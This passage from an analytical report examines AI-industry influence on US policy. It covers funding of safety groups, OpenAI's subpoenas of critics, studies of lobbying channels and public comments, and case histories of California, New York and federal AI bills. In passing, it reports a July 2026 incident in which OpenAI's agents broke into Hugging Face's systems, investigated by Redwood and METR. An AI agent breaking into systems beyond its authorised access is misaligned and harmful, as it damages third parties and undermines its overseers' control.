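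These cases refute the claim that safety advocates as a whole follow Anthropic's line, but they are weaker evidence about the groups that kept quiet. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety wrote that safety organisations rarely criticise Anthropic because they fear losing money or jobs. It supported this by calling the company's leadership "roughly" the field's only funder, which is wrong on the present record because most of Coefficient's money comes from a Facebook fortune. The quiet groups may still plausibly fear offending future donors, but a simpler explanation, also plausible, is that many of them think Anthropic is the best of the frontier developers.

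Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient could have had other reasons, and it did fund the Center for AI Safety, though before the statement appeared. Its next decision about that group will be more informative than its past ones. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, rejects the label "Anthropic Foundation".

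Safety research can depend financially on the AI industry even if no funder gives orders. Researchers from Redwood and METR investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Redwood relies on philanthropy. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that if future grants come from people who own AI shares, a fall in share prices would cut the budget for checking on AI companies. That could happen just when the companies were cutting their own safety spending.

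### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit that Elon Musk had brought against it to demand documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company, including Encode, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk, a competitor, had funded or directed the groups. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, which gave OpenAI some reason to ask.

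The request to Encode also covered its communications about SB 53, a California safety law it had supported. Calvin saw this as an attempt to intimidate a small organisation over a bill that had little to do with Musk. Encode and the Midas Project denied taking Musk's money, and when the dispute became public in October 2025, OpenAI had produced no evidence that they had. Musk's $10 million donation to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 was already known. The subpoenas therefore added almost no public evidence that a competitor was behind OpenAI's critics, though they may have imposed legal costs on those critics.

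### Paid reporters and staged movements

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters at news organisations such as Bloomberg, Time and the Guardian and pays their salaries. Its donors include Coefficient, the Future of Life Institute and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Coefficient had supplied most of Tarbell's funding as of 2025. Tarbell says donors do not control its reporting. The Dossier, a conservative outlet, blames the programme in *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* for making AI coverage resemble "a horror film".

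The funding is a conflict of interest, and readers of a fellow's story should know about it. It is harder to tell whether the funding changes the story, since journalists who already worry about AI are more likely to apply. A fair test would compare the fellows' articles with those of other reporters covering AI for the same newsrooms. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, which discloses its funding from Coefficient and has run an article criticising pro-safety political committees for hiding their donors. The article is some evidence that Transformer's donors do not control its coverage, since they would probably not have wanted it published.

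Some critics think parts of the movement only pretend to have popular support. The Dossier reported that two employees of the Center for AI Safety had set up Humans First, a group aimed at conservatives, without advertising where they worked. Walker found that outside help in starting a group is normal, so the stronger complaint is that the founders didn't advertise their employer, which conservatives deciding whether to join might have wanted to know. To show that a group is staged, a critic would also have to check whether it has real members and whether they have any say in what it does.

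Critics also question paid publicity. TWiST Ticker's *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex* reports that ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Seismic Foundation have worked with social-media influencers to spread warnings about superintelligence. Wilcox (2026), in the opinion article *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, objects that a public relations firm sought interviews for Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic with a warning of catastrophe. The firm's work could explain why so many people heard Coxon's warning, but it is not evidence of whether he believed it.

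The accusation is weakest when critics extend it to local protests against data centres. The Daily Wire described nearly $40 million from foreign donors to groups such as 350.org and the Sierra Club. Some of these groups' chapters coach residents in fighting zoning changes. But these are national environmental organisations with many other campaigns, so the total is weak evidence of how much they spend on data centres. Coaching may help residents win, but people who live beside a building site have their own reasons to protest.

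### What funding can reveal about an argument

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that rich people agreeing with a warning "isn't an argument against it". That is logically correct, just as timber companies' profits did not settle whether the spotted owl needed protection. But most people cannot test a model themselves, so they have to decide how much to trust those who have, and money is relevant to that decision.

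The effect depends on how often the speaker would give the warning if it were false:

odds after hearing the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. A disinterested expert would warn you 90% of the time if it were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were safe. The ratio of those rates is 9, so a warning from this expert raises your estimate to 50%. Another expert, whose salary depends on public alarm, would warn you 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were safe. That ratio is 1.5, so a warning from this expert raises your estimate only to about 14%.

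The second warning is weak evidence of danger, so it is a mistake to conclude from it that the model must be safe. Likewise, reassurance from an investor in AI companies should lower your estimate of the danger a little, but it cannot settle the matter.

Donors can also affect the evidence without changing anyone's mind. If one donor picks ten researchers who already believe that AI is dangerous, all ten may be honest, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten researchers chosen at random. Weiss-Blatt's map of hundreds of organisations with a few common funders is therefore useful as a warning against counting each organisation as a separate opinion, even though many of them disagree about Anthropic.

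Funding matters less when others can check the work. A mathematician who distrusts Coefficient can check every line of a proof it paid for. But Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the July break-in, and hardly anyone else will see what they saw. For findings like these, it is reasonable to ask who paid the investigators and who might pay them next.

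## What interviews, coded news reports and public comments show

Companies can influence policy in ways that mostly don't appear in spending records, such as briefing a legislator over dinner, paying for a university laboratory, keeping test results private or sending a regulator a long technical comment. Researchers have studied these channels by interviewing policy experts, sorting news reports into categories and counting citations in public comments. The interviews and news reports suggest heavy industry influence, but the citation counts mostly do not.

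### What policy experts described

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and three colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They showed interviewees a table of channels through which companies might influence policy and asked them to add any others, say which mattered most in AI policy, and give examples.

Fifteen interviews pointed to agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. For instance, companies tell officials that regulation would make the United States lose an "arms race" with China. They also publish their own safety policies, so that debate about the law starts from what they already do. A former congressional staffer said companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", where they know more than their critics. This fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics.

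Advocacy, which covers private meetings, dinners and panels as well as formal lobbying, came up in thirteen interviews. One researcher said elected officials feel obliged to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. The researcher also thought governments defer most to what looks like an industry consensus, which a trade association can present even when a few large members decide its position.

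Academic capture, which came up in ten interviews, occurs when companies' money, jobs or computing power shape what scholars study. An AI ethics researcher described asking a small group of academics, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and a large share had. The story shows how common such ties are, but these academics had evidently remained critical. The former staffer described a subtler method, in which companies support scholars who already agree with them, so that officials hear more from one side even though no one has had to change their mind.

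In nine interviews, people mentioned information management, which means withholding facts that officials need or releasing only flattering ones. One example was OpenAI's decision to publish less about GPT-4 than it had about earlier models. In seven interviews, people mentioned media capture, such as paying for sponsored articles, and in seven they mentioned status, as when politicians want to be seen with a "cool tech CEO".

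Experts in only four interviews named donations and gifts as important, but the interviews took place more than a year before Leading the Future launched, and another expert expected donations to matter later. One expert doubted that developers wanted regulation to keep out competitors, on the grounds that the companies had yet to make AI a commercial success, which is no longer true.

Wei and colleagues found their interviewees through lists of AI policy experts, web searches and referrals from people they knew. They sought varied backgrounds but approached nobody then working for a company that builds general-purpose models. Two of the interviews were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, and four with people at European think tanks. Interviews suit the subject because much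 lobbying happens in private. But the share who mentioned agenda-setting, 15 out of 17, is not a reliable estimate of how many AI policy experts worry about it, because the sample was not random and people who have just read a list of channels are more likely to mention what is on it.

The interviewees were also less alarmed than these counts suggest, since most did not think that American AI policy had already been captured.

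The interviews covered only corporate influence, so they can't show whether safety advocates use the same channels less than companies do. Advocates do use some of them. Open Philanthropy, for instance, paid for congressional fellows and for work at RAND, whose technology and security centre carried out this study.

### What researchers found in news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for examples of corporate influence in 100 news articles. They first listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, based on earlier research, news reports and the history of industries such as tobacco and oil. The mechanisms fall into five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicting roles, market power, avoiding the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate.

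Two members of the team read each article separately. They recorded every mechanism they saw and copied out the passage that supported it, then met to settle their differences. Before meeting, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one in common for another 44, and none in common for 35. One disagreement was over an article about a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a German defence start-up. One reader saw economic coercion of the German government and the other did not, so the team narrowed the definition to explicit threats and dropped the label.

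The team found 249 instances across 89 of the articles. Another pair of readers could easily have reached a different total, because the two readers disagreed so much at the start. Exact agreement is hard with 27 options, though, and discussion corrected some plain mistakes. The most common instances were attempts to shape public debate and the avoidance or disputed interpretation of existing laws. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles.

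The researchers chose articles likely to contain capture, so these numbers are not rates of capture. They drew 25 articles from a collection they had built around regulation and industry narratives. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around three global AI summits, with headlines containing words such as "Nvidia", "antitrust" or "regulation". Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set and 3% of the second, or about 12 articles in all. If they had used 50 articles of each kind and found lobbying at the same rates, the overall share would have been about 21% instead of 12%.

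Even a random sample of the news would overrepresent unusual events, because editors print what is new or surprising. A minister joining an AI company is more likely to be reported than a routine meeting about a definition. The average number of mechanisms per Reuters article rose from about two to about three by early 2025. Companies may have become more aggressive, but reporters also had different events to cover at that time, including Trump's return to office and the Paris summit.

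The definitions are also broad. A company that publicly complains about unfair rules is "playing victim", even if the rules are unfair. Ignoring copyright law is also included, although breaking a rule is different from influencing one. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, most of the 249 instances could show only that a company acted, not that policy changed as a result. Birhane and colleagues accept that their data cannot link mechanisms to regulatory outcomes, yet they conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. Their list is more useful as a guide to what investigators should look for.

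### What commenters cite

One way to influence a regulator is to supply more technical material than anyone else can produce or check. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this information capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it by counting the sources people cite when they write to federal agencies about AI.

The researchers chose 40 dockets, the public files that agencies keep on proposed rules or requests for information. Each was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. Together the dockets held 13,698 comments, and the researchers analysed 2,664 of them. They used Google's Gemini model to extract the citations and checked its output against 101 documents they had marked by hand.

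Long comments contain more citations, so the researchers used a statistical model to compare commenters at equal length. In simplified form, its estimates amount to

expected citations = 4.0 × group ratio × (length ÷ typical length)^1.26

where 4.0 is the number expected in a business comment of typical length. The last column below multiplies that number by each group's ratio.

| Commenter | Ratio to business, at equal length | Expected citations at typical length |
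|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil-society group | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Based on results like these, Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

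The conclusion is reasonable for comments of equal length, but holding length constant removes part of what Wagner was worried about. In the model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by 2^1.26, or about 2.4, so a company that wrote twice as much as a university would be expected to cite just as many sources. Businesses also filed 709 of the 2,664 comments, more than any other group. To test whether companies flood regulators with material, researchers would need to compare the total volume from each side as well as its citation density.

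Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, and government sources at more than twice the rate. Companies may also rely on their associations to cite some of these sources for them. The "business" row alone therefore leaves out the legal arguments that associations make for their members.

Businesses did not cite their own research unusually often, either. Of all the self-citations, 55% came from 38 commenters: 13 civil-society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. About 40% of the research works that universities cited were their own, compared with about 16% for businesses. These figures, from Tran and colleagues, contradict the statement in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. Businesses did differ in that 64% of the research they cited from their own staff had not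 yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities.

The researchers describe civil-society groups as "honest brokers" because the groups drew on many kinds of sources. The data don't fully support this label. An advocacy group can cite a court case, a government report and ten research papers that all support the same demand, and the researchers did not record what commenters wanted or how they used their sources. The researchers also grouped AI safety groups with civil-rights and consumer groups, so the study can't show whether safety advocates argue more fairly than companies do.

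Before the analysis, the researchers removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, or 76% of the total. Individuals wrote at least 8,327 of them. Short comments rarely contain citations, so removing them suits a study of evidence, but the "individual" row covers only people who wrote at length. The researchers also removed mass campaigns, including near-identical letters in which an artist and a small-business owner objected to AI companies training on their work. A regulator learns little about the technology from a shared template, but the letters can still show that many people are worried about their livelihoods.

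### What governments did with the comments

In February 2025 the White House asked for ideas for a national AI Action Plan, and later published 10,068 responses. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used software that detects recurring topics to compare the responses with the finished plan. Individuals wrote mostly about how AI would affect people's lives, while other groups were more concerned with its development. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's interest in security, policy and development.

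That match is consistent with industry influence, but it could have arisen without any. A presidential order in January 2025 had already called for removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Officials following that order would have produced a plan resembling the companies' letters even if they had read none of them. Readers can also infer little about a company's position from the topics it raises. Nvidia and Anthropic both care about chip exports, for example, but want opposite things.

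*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) found similar divisions by reading 45 of the submissions closely and using an AI model to classify the full set. Most of the technology industry wanted light regulation, but older suppliers of business software and equipment often presented themselves as advocates of responsible AI. Frontier developers and internet platforms tended to want faster progress, though Anthropic was a notable exception in pressing for safety. Given these disagreements, even a plan that reflected "the private sector" must have disappointed some companies.

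The two large studies of comments also separated industry from other groups differently. Carvão and colleagues counted trade associations, JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo as civil society, while Tran's team gave trade associations their own category. The studies also treated short letters differently. Carvão's team discarded only 485 responses, about 5%, for lack of policy content, including one that just asked for data centres in Utah. A claim about what "civil society" or "the public" told the government therefore depends heavily on which study it comes from.

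In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined who took part in consultations in three countries, how the governments reached participants, and whether officials showed that they had used the comments. Australia received 510 submissions on responsible AI, the United States 326 on models with openly available weights, and Colombia 73 on a national AI roadmap. All three acknowledged the comments, but Aaronson and Moreno rated none of the governments as responsive.

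Colombia provides the clearest support for that verdict. Its science ministry gave people nine days to comment and published the final roadmap six days later, with the draft's structure and content largely unchanged. The ministry told the researchers that it had analysed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones, but the roadmap did not mark any changes made in response.

The verdict seems harsh for Australia, which held a two-month consultation with a town hall and several roundtables. Its government then explained how the comments had led it to set up a temporary expert group on AI safeguards, which is some evidence of a response, even if the group was a small concession. But the government also named the software company Salesforce among those whose suggestions it had addressed, so responding to comments does not necessarily mean responding to ordinary citizens.

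In the American consultation, individuals sent 74% of the comments and firms 9%. The agency said in its report that it had sought comments, but it did not say how they had affected its conclusions. Many anonymous contributors argued strongly for open-source AI, which Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also support. If the agency had agreed with them, comparing the comments with the report could not have shown whether it was listening to the individuals or to the companies.

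### Why the results differ

The studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things.

| Study | Material | What it treated as a sign of influence | Did it trace a change in a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 17 interviews | Experts' judgement that a channel matters | No |
| Birhane and colleagues | 100 news articles | Reported conduct that fits one of 27 labels | No |
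| Tran and colleagues | 2,664 comments | More citations, or more technical ones, from business | No |
| Karakanta and colleagues | Letters on the Action Plan | Topics shared with the finished plan | No, it compared topics |
| Aaronson and Moreno | Three consultations | Governments' accounts of how they used comments | Only through those accounts |

Only one of the 17 interviews in 2024 mentioned information overload, the channel closest to the one that Tran's team tested. More of the experts worried about companies withholding information, and counting citations cannot reveal a safety test that a developer never disclosed. The low citation counts are therefore weak evidence against the kinds of influence that the experts feared most.

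Comments also record only what companies are willing to put in writing. Wei and colleagues noted, based on press reports, that many companies support AI regulation in public but much less in private. One of their interviewees, a policy executive at a European think tank, thought the most important stage might come before anyone drafts a law. By the time an agency invites comments, it has often decided which problem it wants to solve.

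The researchers also looked for different things. Wei's and Birhane's teams searched for harmful corporate influence, so they had many opportunities to find it and few to record companies that lobbied and lost. Tran's team found that business came out behind. Its test was fairer because the measure it chose allowed for that result, but it tested a narrower claim.

### Linking a comment to a changed rule

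Many of the 40 dockets have not led to a regulation, so Tran and colleagues had no final text to check for the effects of comments. Research on other federal rules has produced conflicting results. According to Tran and colleagues' review, early studies found little sign of disproportionate business influence, while later work by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that businesses had more influence than other commenters. Alexander Love examined 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. He argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect themselves in court. A mention in the final rule is therefore poor evidence that a commenter influenced it.

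In a better test, researchers would first divide the draft into separate duties, definitions and exemptions. They would record which changes each commenter requested and who opposed them, then check the final text for those changes. They would also need to note changes that nobody requested, since agencies revise drafts for their own reasons.

Simple success rates could still mislead if one side made more requests that nobody opposed. Suppose companies ask for 40 changes and get 20, while civil-society groups ask for 40 and get ten. The companies seem twice as successful. But if 15 of their successes were unopposed corrections of drafting errors, and every other request on either side was disputed, then the companies won five of 25 disputed changes (20%) and the civil-society groups won ten of 40 (25%).

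Even a high success rate on disputed points would not prove that the comments caused the changes, because the agency might already have favoured those changes. Wording copied from the comments would help show that they had an effect, as would internal drafts showing when officials changed their minds. To see whether a company had made the same case in private, researchers would also need officials' calendars and correspondence, some of which they could request under freedom-of-information law.

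Two current proceedings could provide such a test. Companies have until about mid-January 2027 to comment on the Commerce Department's new chip-export rule, so researchers can compare any revised version with the one now in force. They can also compare the FTC's proposed statement on preemption, which has been published, with any final version. Researchers would need earlier drafts of both texts to see what companies persuaded officials to include or leave out before publication.

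## Case histories: state and federal AI bills in the United States

Legislatures publish successive versions of their bills, and several companies have published the changes they wanted, so it is sometimes possible to match a company's request to a changed clause. Each case history covers what each party asked for, what changed in the text, who got the result they wanted, and what else could explain that result.

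### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required companies to run safety tests on models that cost more than $100 million to train (Brice 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Developers would also have faced a form of liability for "critical harms" such as cyberattacks (Gluck 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Early versions would have created a state agency for frontier models and made developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury.

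In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. The company opposed the new agency and wanted the state to rely mainly on penalties after a catastrophe. In August Wiener removed the agency and the perjury clause, and barred the attorney general from seeking civil penalties unless a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. He said publicly that he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

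The written request, the matching change and the acknowledgement from the bill's author are unusually good evidence of influence, but weaker evidence of capture. The changes reduced the state's power to act before a disaster, and providing that power was much of the bill's purpose. But Anthropic argued that the science was too young for detailed rules, and a legislator could have agreed with that without any pressure.

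The amendments did not win over the rest of the industry. OpenAI wrote that frontier safety was a matter for Congress, and Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill. A year earlier, OpenAI had publicly advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Its two positions are compatible if it wanted only federal rules, but they also fit the suspicion that companies are more willing to support regulation before there is a specific bill.

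Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, quoted by The Hill, he objected that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's three sponsors, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development.

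The bill's opponents won, but their lobbying may not have caused the veto. Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress had also opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom, who had national ambitions, had reason to listen to them. He may also have meant his stated objection to the bill's size threshold, but that can't be the whole explanation, because he signed another bill with a size threshold exactly a year later.

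### SB 53: disclosure without liability

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended making developers disclose more about their safety practices. Wiener then rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, along those lines. The new version left out the liability provisions that had caused much of the controversy in 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. A July version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September. Technology companies had opposed similar requirements elsewhere. Their opposition may explain the change, but it is not evidence that any particular company asked for it.

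In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with the state's requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September and was the only leading developer to back it, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic pushes states to compete on ever-tougher AI safety rules* (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

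When Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, safety groups got a much weaker law than SB 1047, the bill they had sought a year earlier. The companies that had opposed SB 1047 avoided its liability rules without having to support SB 53. The weaker text may also reflect the recommendation of Newsom's academic advisers, who had studied the question for months and favored disclosure. Their report and the companies' earlier objections both supported a weaker law, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

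### Whether the thresholds shield incumbents

The thresholds in safety laws mostly contradict the claim that start-ups could not afford to comply, which is usually what critics mean when they say these laws shield large developers. The table includes some later proposals because legislators changed the definitions as they copied and revised one another's work. An "operation" is one arithmetic step in training a model.

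| Measure | Basic coverage | Who has the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | Models costing over $100 million to train | The same developers |
| SB 53, California | Models trained with over 10^26 operations | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| RAISE Act as first passed, New York | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | The same developers |
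| HB 286, Utah, not enacted | Models above 10^26 operations | Developers earning at least $500 million a year |
| Anthropic's federal proposal, 2026 | Models above 10^25 operations, and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending | The same developers |
| FRONTIER Act, pending | Models above 10^26 operations | Two higher tiers, with revenue over $50 million and $1 billion in AI spending, or revenue over $5 billion and $10 billion in spending |

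A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model falls outside all of these. In an October 2025 statement, Amodei said that Anthropic had supported SB 53's $500 million exemption and had proposed an early version of it. A company trying to use the law to push start-ups out of the market would be unlikely to propose exempting them.

But the exemption is incomplete. Any company that trains a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents, however little the company earns. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the bill covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and not start-ups, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Few start-ups can afford enough computing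 power to reach the threshold today, but more will as chips improve. The bill lets a federal official raise the thresholds over time, which would help if the official did so promptly.

Revenue thresholds also exempt some companies that most people would consider large from the heavier duties. Suppose a new laboratory raises $5 billion, spends it all on training and has no product yet. It would escape those duties under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act because it has almost no revenue. Anthropic's formula would cover it, since spending alone is enough. That closes a safety gap, but it would also burden well-funded newcomers that might threaten Anthropic, so the wording is consistent with either concern for safety or a wish to hinder competitors.

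A bill with a threshold for coverage can still raise rivals' costs among the companies it covers. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the maximum fine for one violation would equal about 0.5% of its daily revenue. For a developer earning $500 million a year, or about $1.37 million a day, the same fine would equal 73% of daily revenue. Anthropic (2026) proposed instead that penalties rise with a company's global revenue, which would cost Anthropic more and its smaller competitors less. On fines, at least, this proposal is evidence against the theory that Anthropic wants rules its rivals can't afford.

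### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. As passed, the bill would have gone further than SB 53 by barring developers from releasing models that posed certain severe risks. Governor Kathy Hochul took six months to act on the bill.

OpenAI pressed Hochul to match California's law and go no further, according to Terms.Law (2026). Anthropic did not endorse the version that passed. Its co-founder Jack Clark complained in June that the bill was too broad and that large fines for minor violations could endanger smaller companies. Safety groups wanted Hochul to sign the bill unchanged.

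Hochul signed the bill in December after the sponsors agreed to a rewrite based largely on SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The heavier duties now applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as in California.

New York still went further than California in some respects. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and a new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee the developers. OpenAI therefore got most, but not all, of what it asked for.

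The changes fit Culpepper's prediction that companies do best when few people are watching. The legislature passed the strict version publicly and by wide margins, and the governor's staff then negotiated the weaker one. In *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026), OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, takes credit for success in both California and New York. Lobbyists have an obvious reason to claim credit, and OpenAI had not endorsed the California bill.

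Hochul had reasons independent of lobbying to copy California. Companies were already preparing to comply with SB 53, and President Trump was threatening to sue states with burdensome AI laws. New York's lobbying filings, like the federal ones, don't include the wording lobbyists requested, so they could not show whether she would have made the same changes without lobbying.

### Illinois and Massachusetts separate the companies

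In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published rival plans for state law. Writing for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) urged states to pass matching laws until these amount to a national standard, and warned against "policy creep". Anthropic wanted each state to set a higher standard than the last.

The difference mattered little in Illinois, where both companies endorsed SB 315, which added outside audits to the duties already found in California and New York. The American Innovators Network, a trade group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed the bill, but the Illinois House passed it unanimously in May 2026. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, announced its support only after the bill had passed. By then, an endorsement required no concession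 and could not affect the result.

OpenAI and Anthropic did disagree over another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have given developers some legal protection if their models caused large-scale harm. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic lobbied against it. Anthropic's opposition is hard to explain as an attempt to gain an advantage, because the bill would have protected Anthropic too.

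AI companies split more clearly over regulation itself in Massachusetts. A bill there would make developers hire independent evaluators to check their models for catastrophic risks every few months. Anthropic and safety groups supported it, while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic already publishes regular risk reports and gives outside reviewers access to some of its work, so it might find the requirement cheaper to meet than its competitors. That would give it a commercial reason to support the bill, though not necessarily its main reason.

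### How 99 senators came to oppose the moratorium

Companies that disliked state laws could also ask Congress to override them. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed exempting developers from state rules on frontier model security if they voluntarily let the federal government review their models, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Republicans in Congress proposed a much broader override, a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The House passed it in May as part of a budget bill, and Senator Ted Cruz then tied a similar provision to federal broadband money.

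The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging the Senate to adopt the moratorium. Andreessen Horowitz also backed it. Amodei opposed it in a New York Times article, and safety groups campaigned against it. The opposition would probably have lost if it had consisted only of people worried about catastrophe.

The moratorium drew a larger opposition because it covered so many kinds of law. Forty state attorneys general objected that they would lose the power to enforce existing laws. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, complained that Congress was taking powers from the states. Child-safety groups feared losing rules on chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Musicians and their labels wanted to keep laws like Tennessee's, which had protected performers against AI copies of their voices since 2024. These groups had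 little else in common, and many had no view on frontier models.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose constituents included Nashville's music industry, had spent years on a children's online safety bill. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. But the exemption would not have covered laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and her allies warned that companies would use that phrase in court. Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day later and joined Democrats in proposing to remove the moratorium. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

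The result was a clear defeat for the companies, but fewer senators had opposed them than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to remove his own provision once it was certain to fail, and many of his colleagues had no reason to defend it at the end of an all-night session. The opponents also benefited because Republican leaders needed to pass the rest of the budget bill and could not risk losing votes over a side issue.

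The opponents' victory is still poor evidence that a diffuse public interest can win without help. Attorneys general, governors and record labels all had concentrated stakes, and most could reach a senator without hiring a lobbyist. Olson's theory predicts that a diffuse interest will have allies like these when it wins.

### The second attempt and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 to pass preemption (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. That attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Wiener complained to The New Republic that preemption "keeps coming back".

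In Executive Order 14365 of December 11, Trump then turned to lawsuits and threats to funding from a $42.5 billion broadband programme. Safety groups and many state officials objected, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed federal preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

The order could not cancel any law, but the administration may have got some of what it wanted through pressure. In Utah, State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and, for popular chatbots, child-protection plans. A House committee approved it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate on February 12, 2026,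 calling the bill "unfixable", and that the bill died in the Senate.

The sequence suggests that the letter mattered, though a company's lobbying report would not mention it. The sequence does not show that a company asked for the letter, because the White House already opposed such laws. The dispute did not keep Fiefia from defeating a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

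Colorado is the other possible success. Its 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems was the only state law that Trump singled out in the order, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI challenged it in court. The legislature replaced the law before any judge ruled, and the new version dropped many of its testing requirements, as Broadband Breakfast noted. But Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the original when he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it in 2025, so the lawsuits probably sped up a retreat that was already under way.

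Industry lobbying was less successful in Connecticut. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, testified against a broad AI bill in March 2026 and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it in May. He signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Where federal legislation stands

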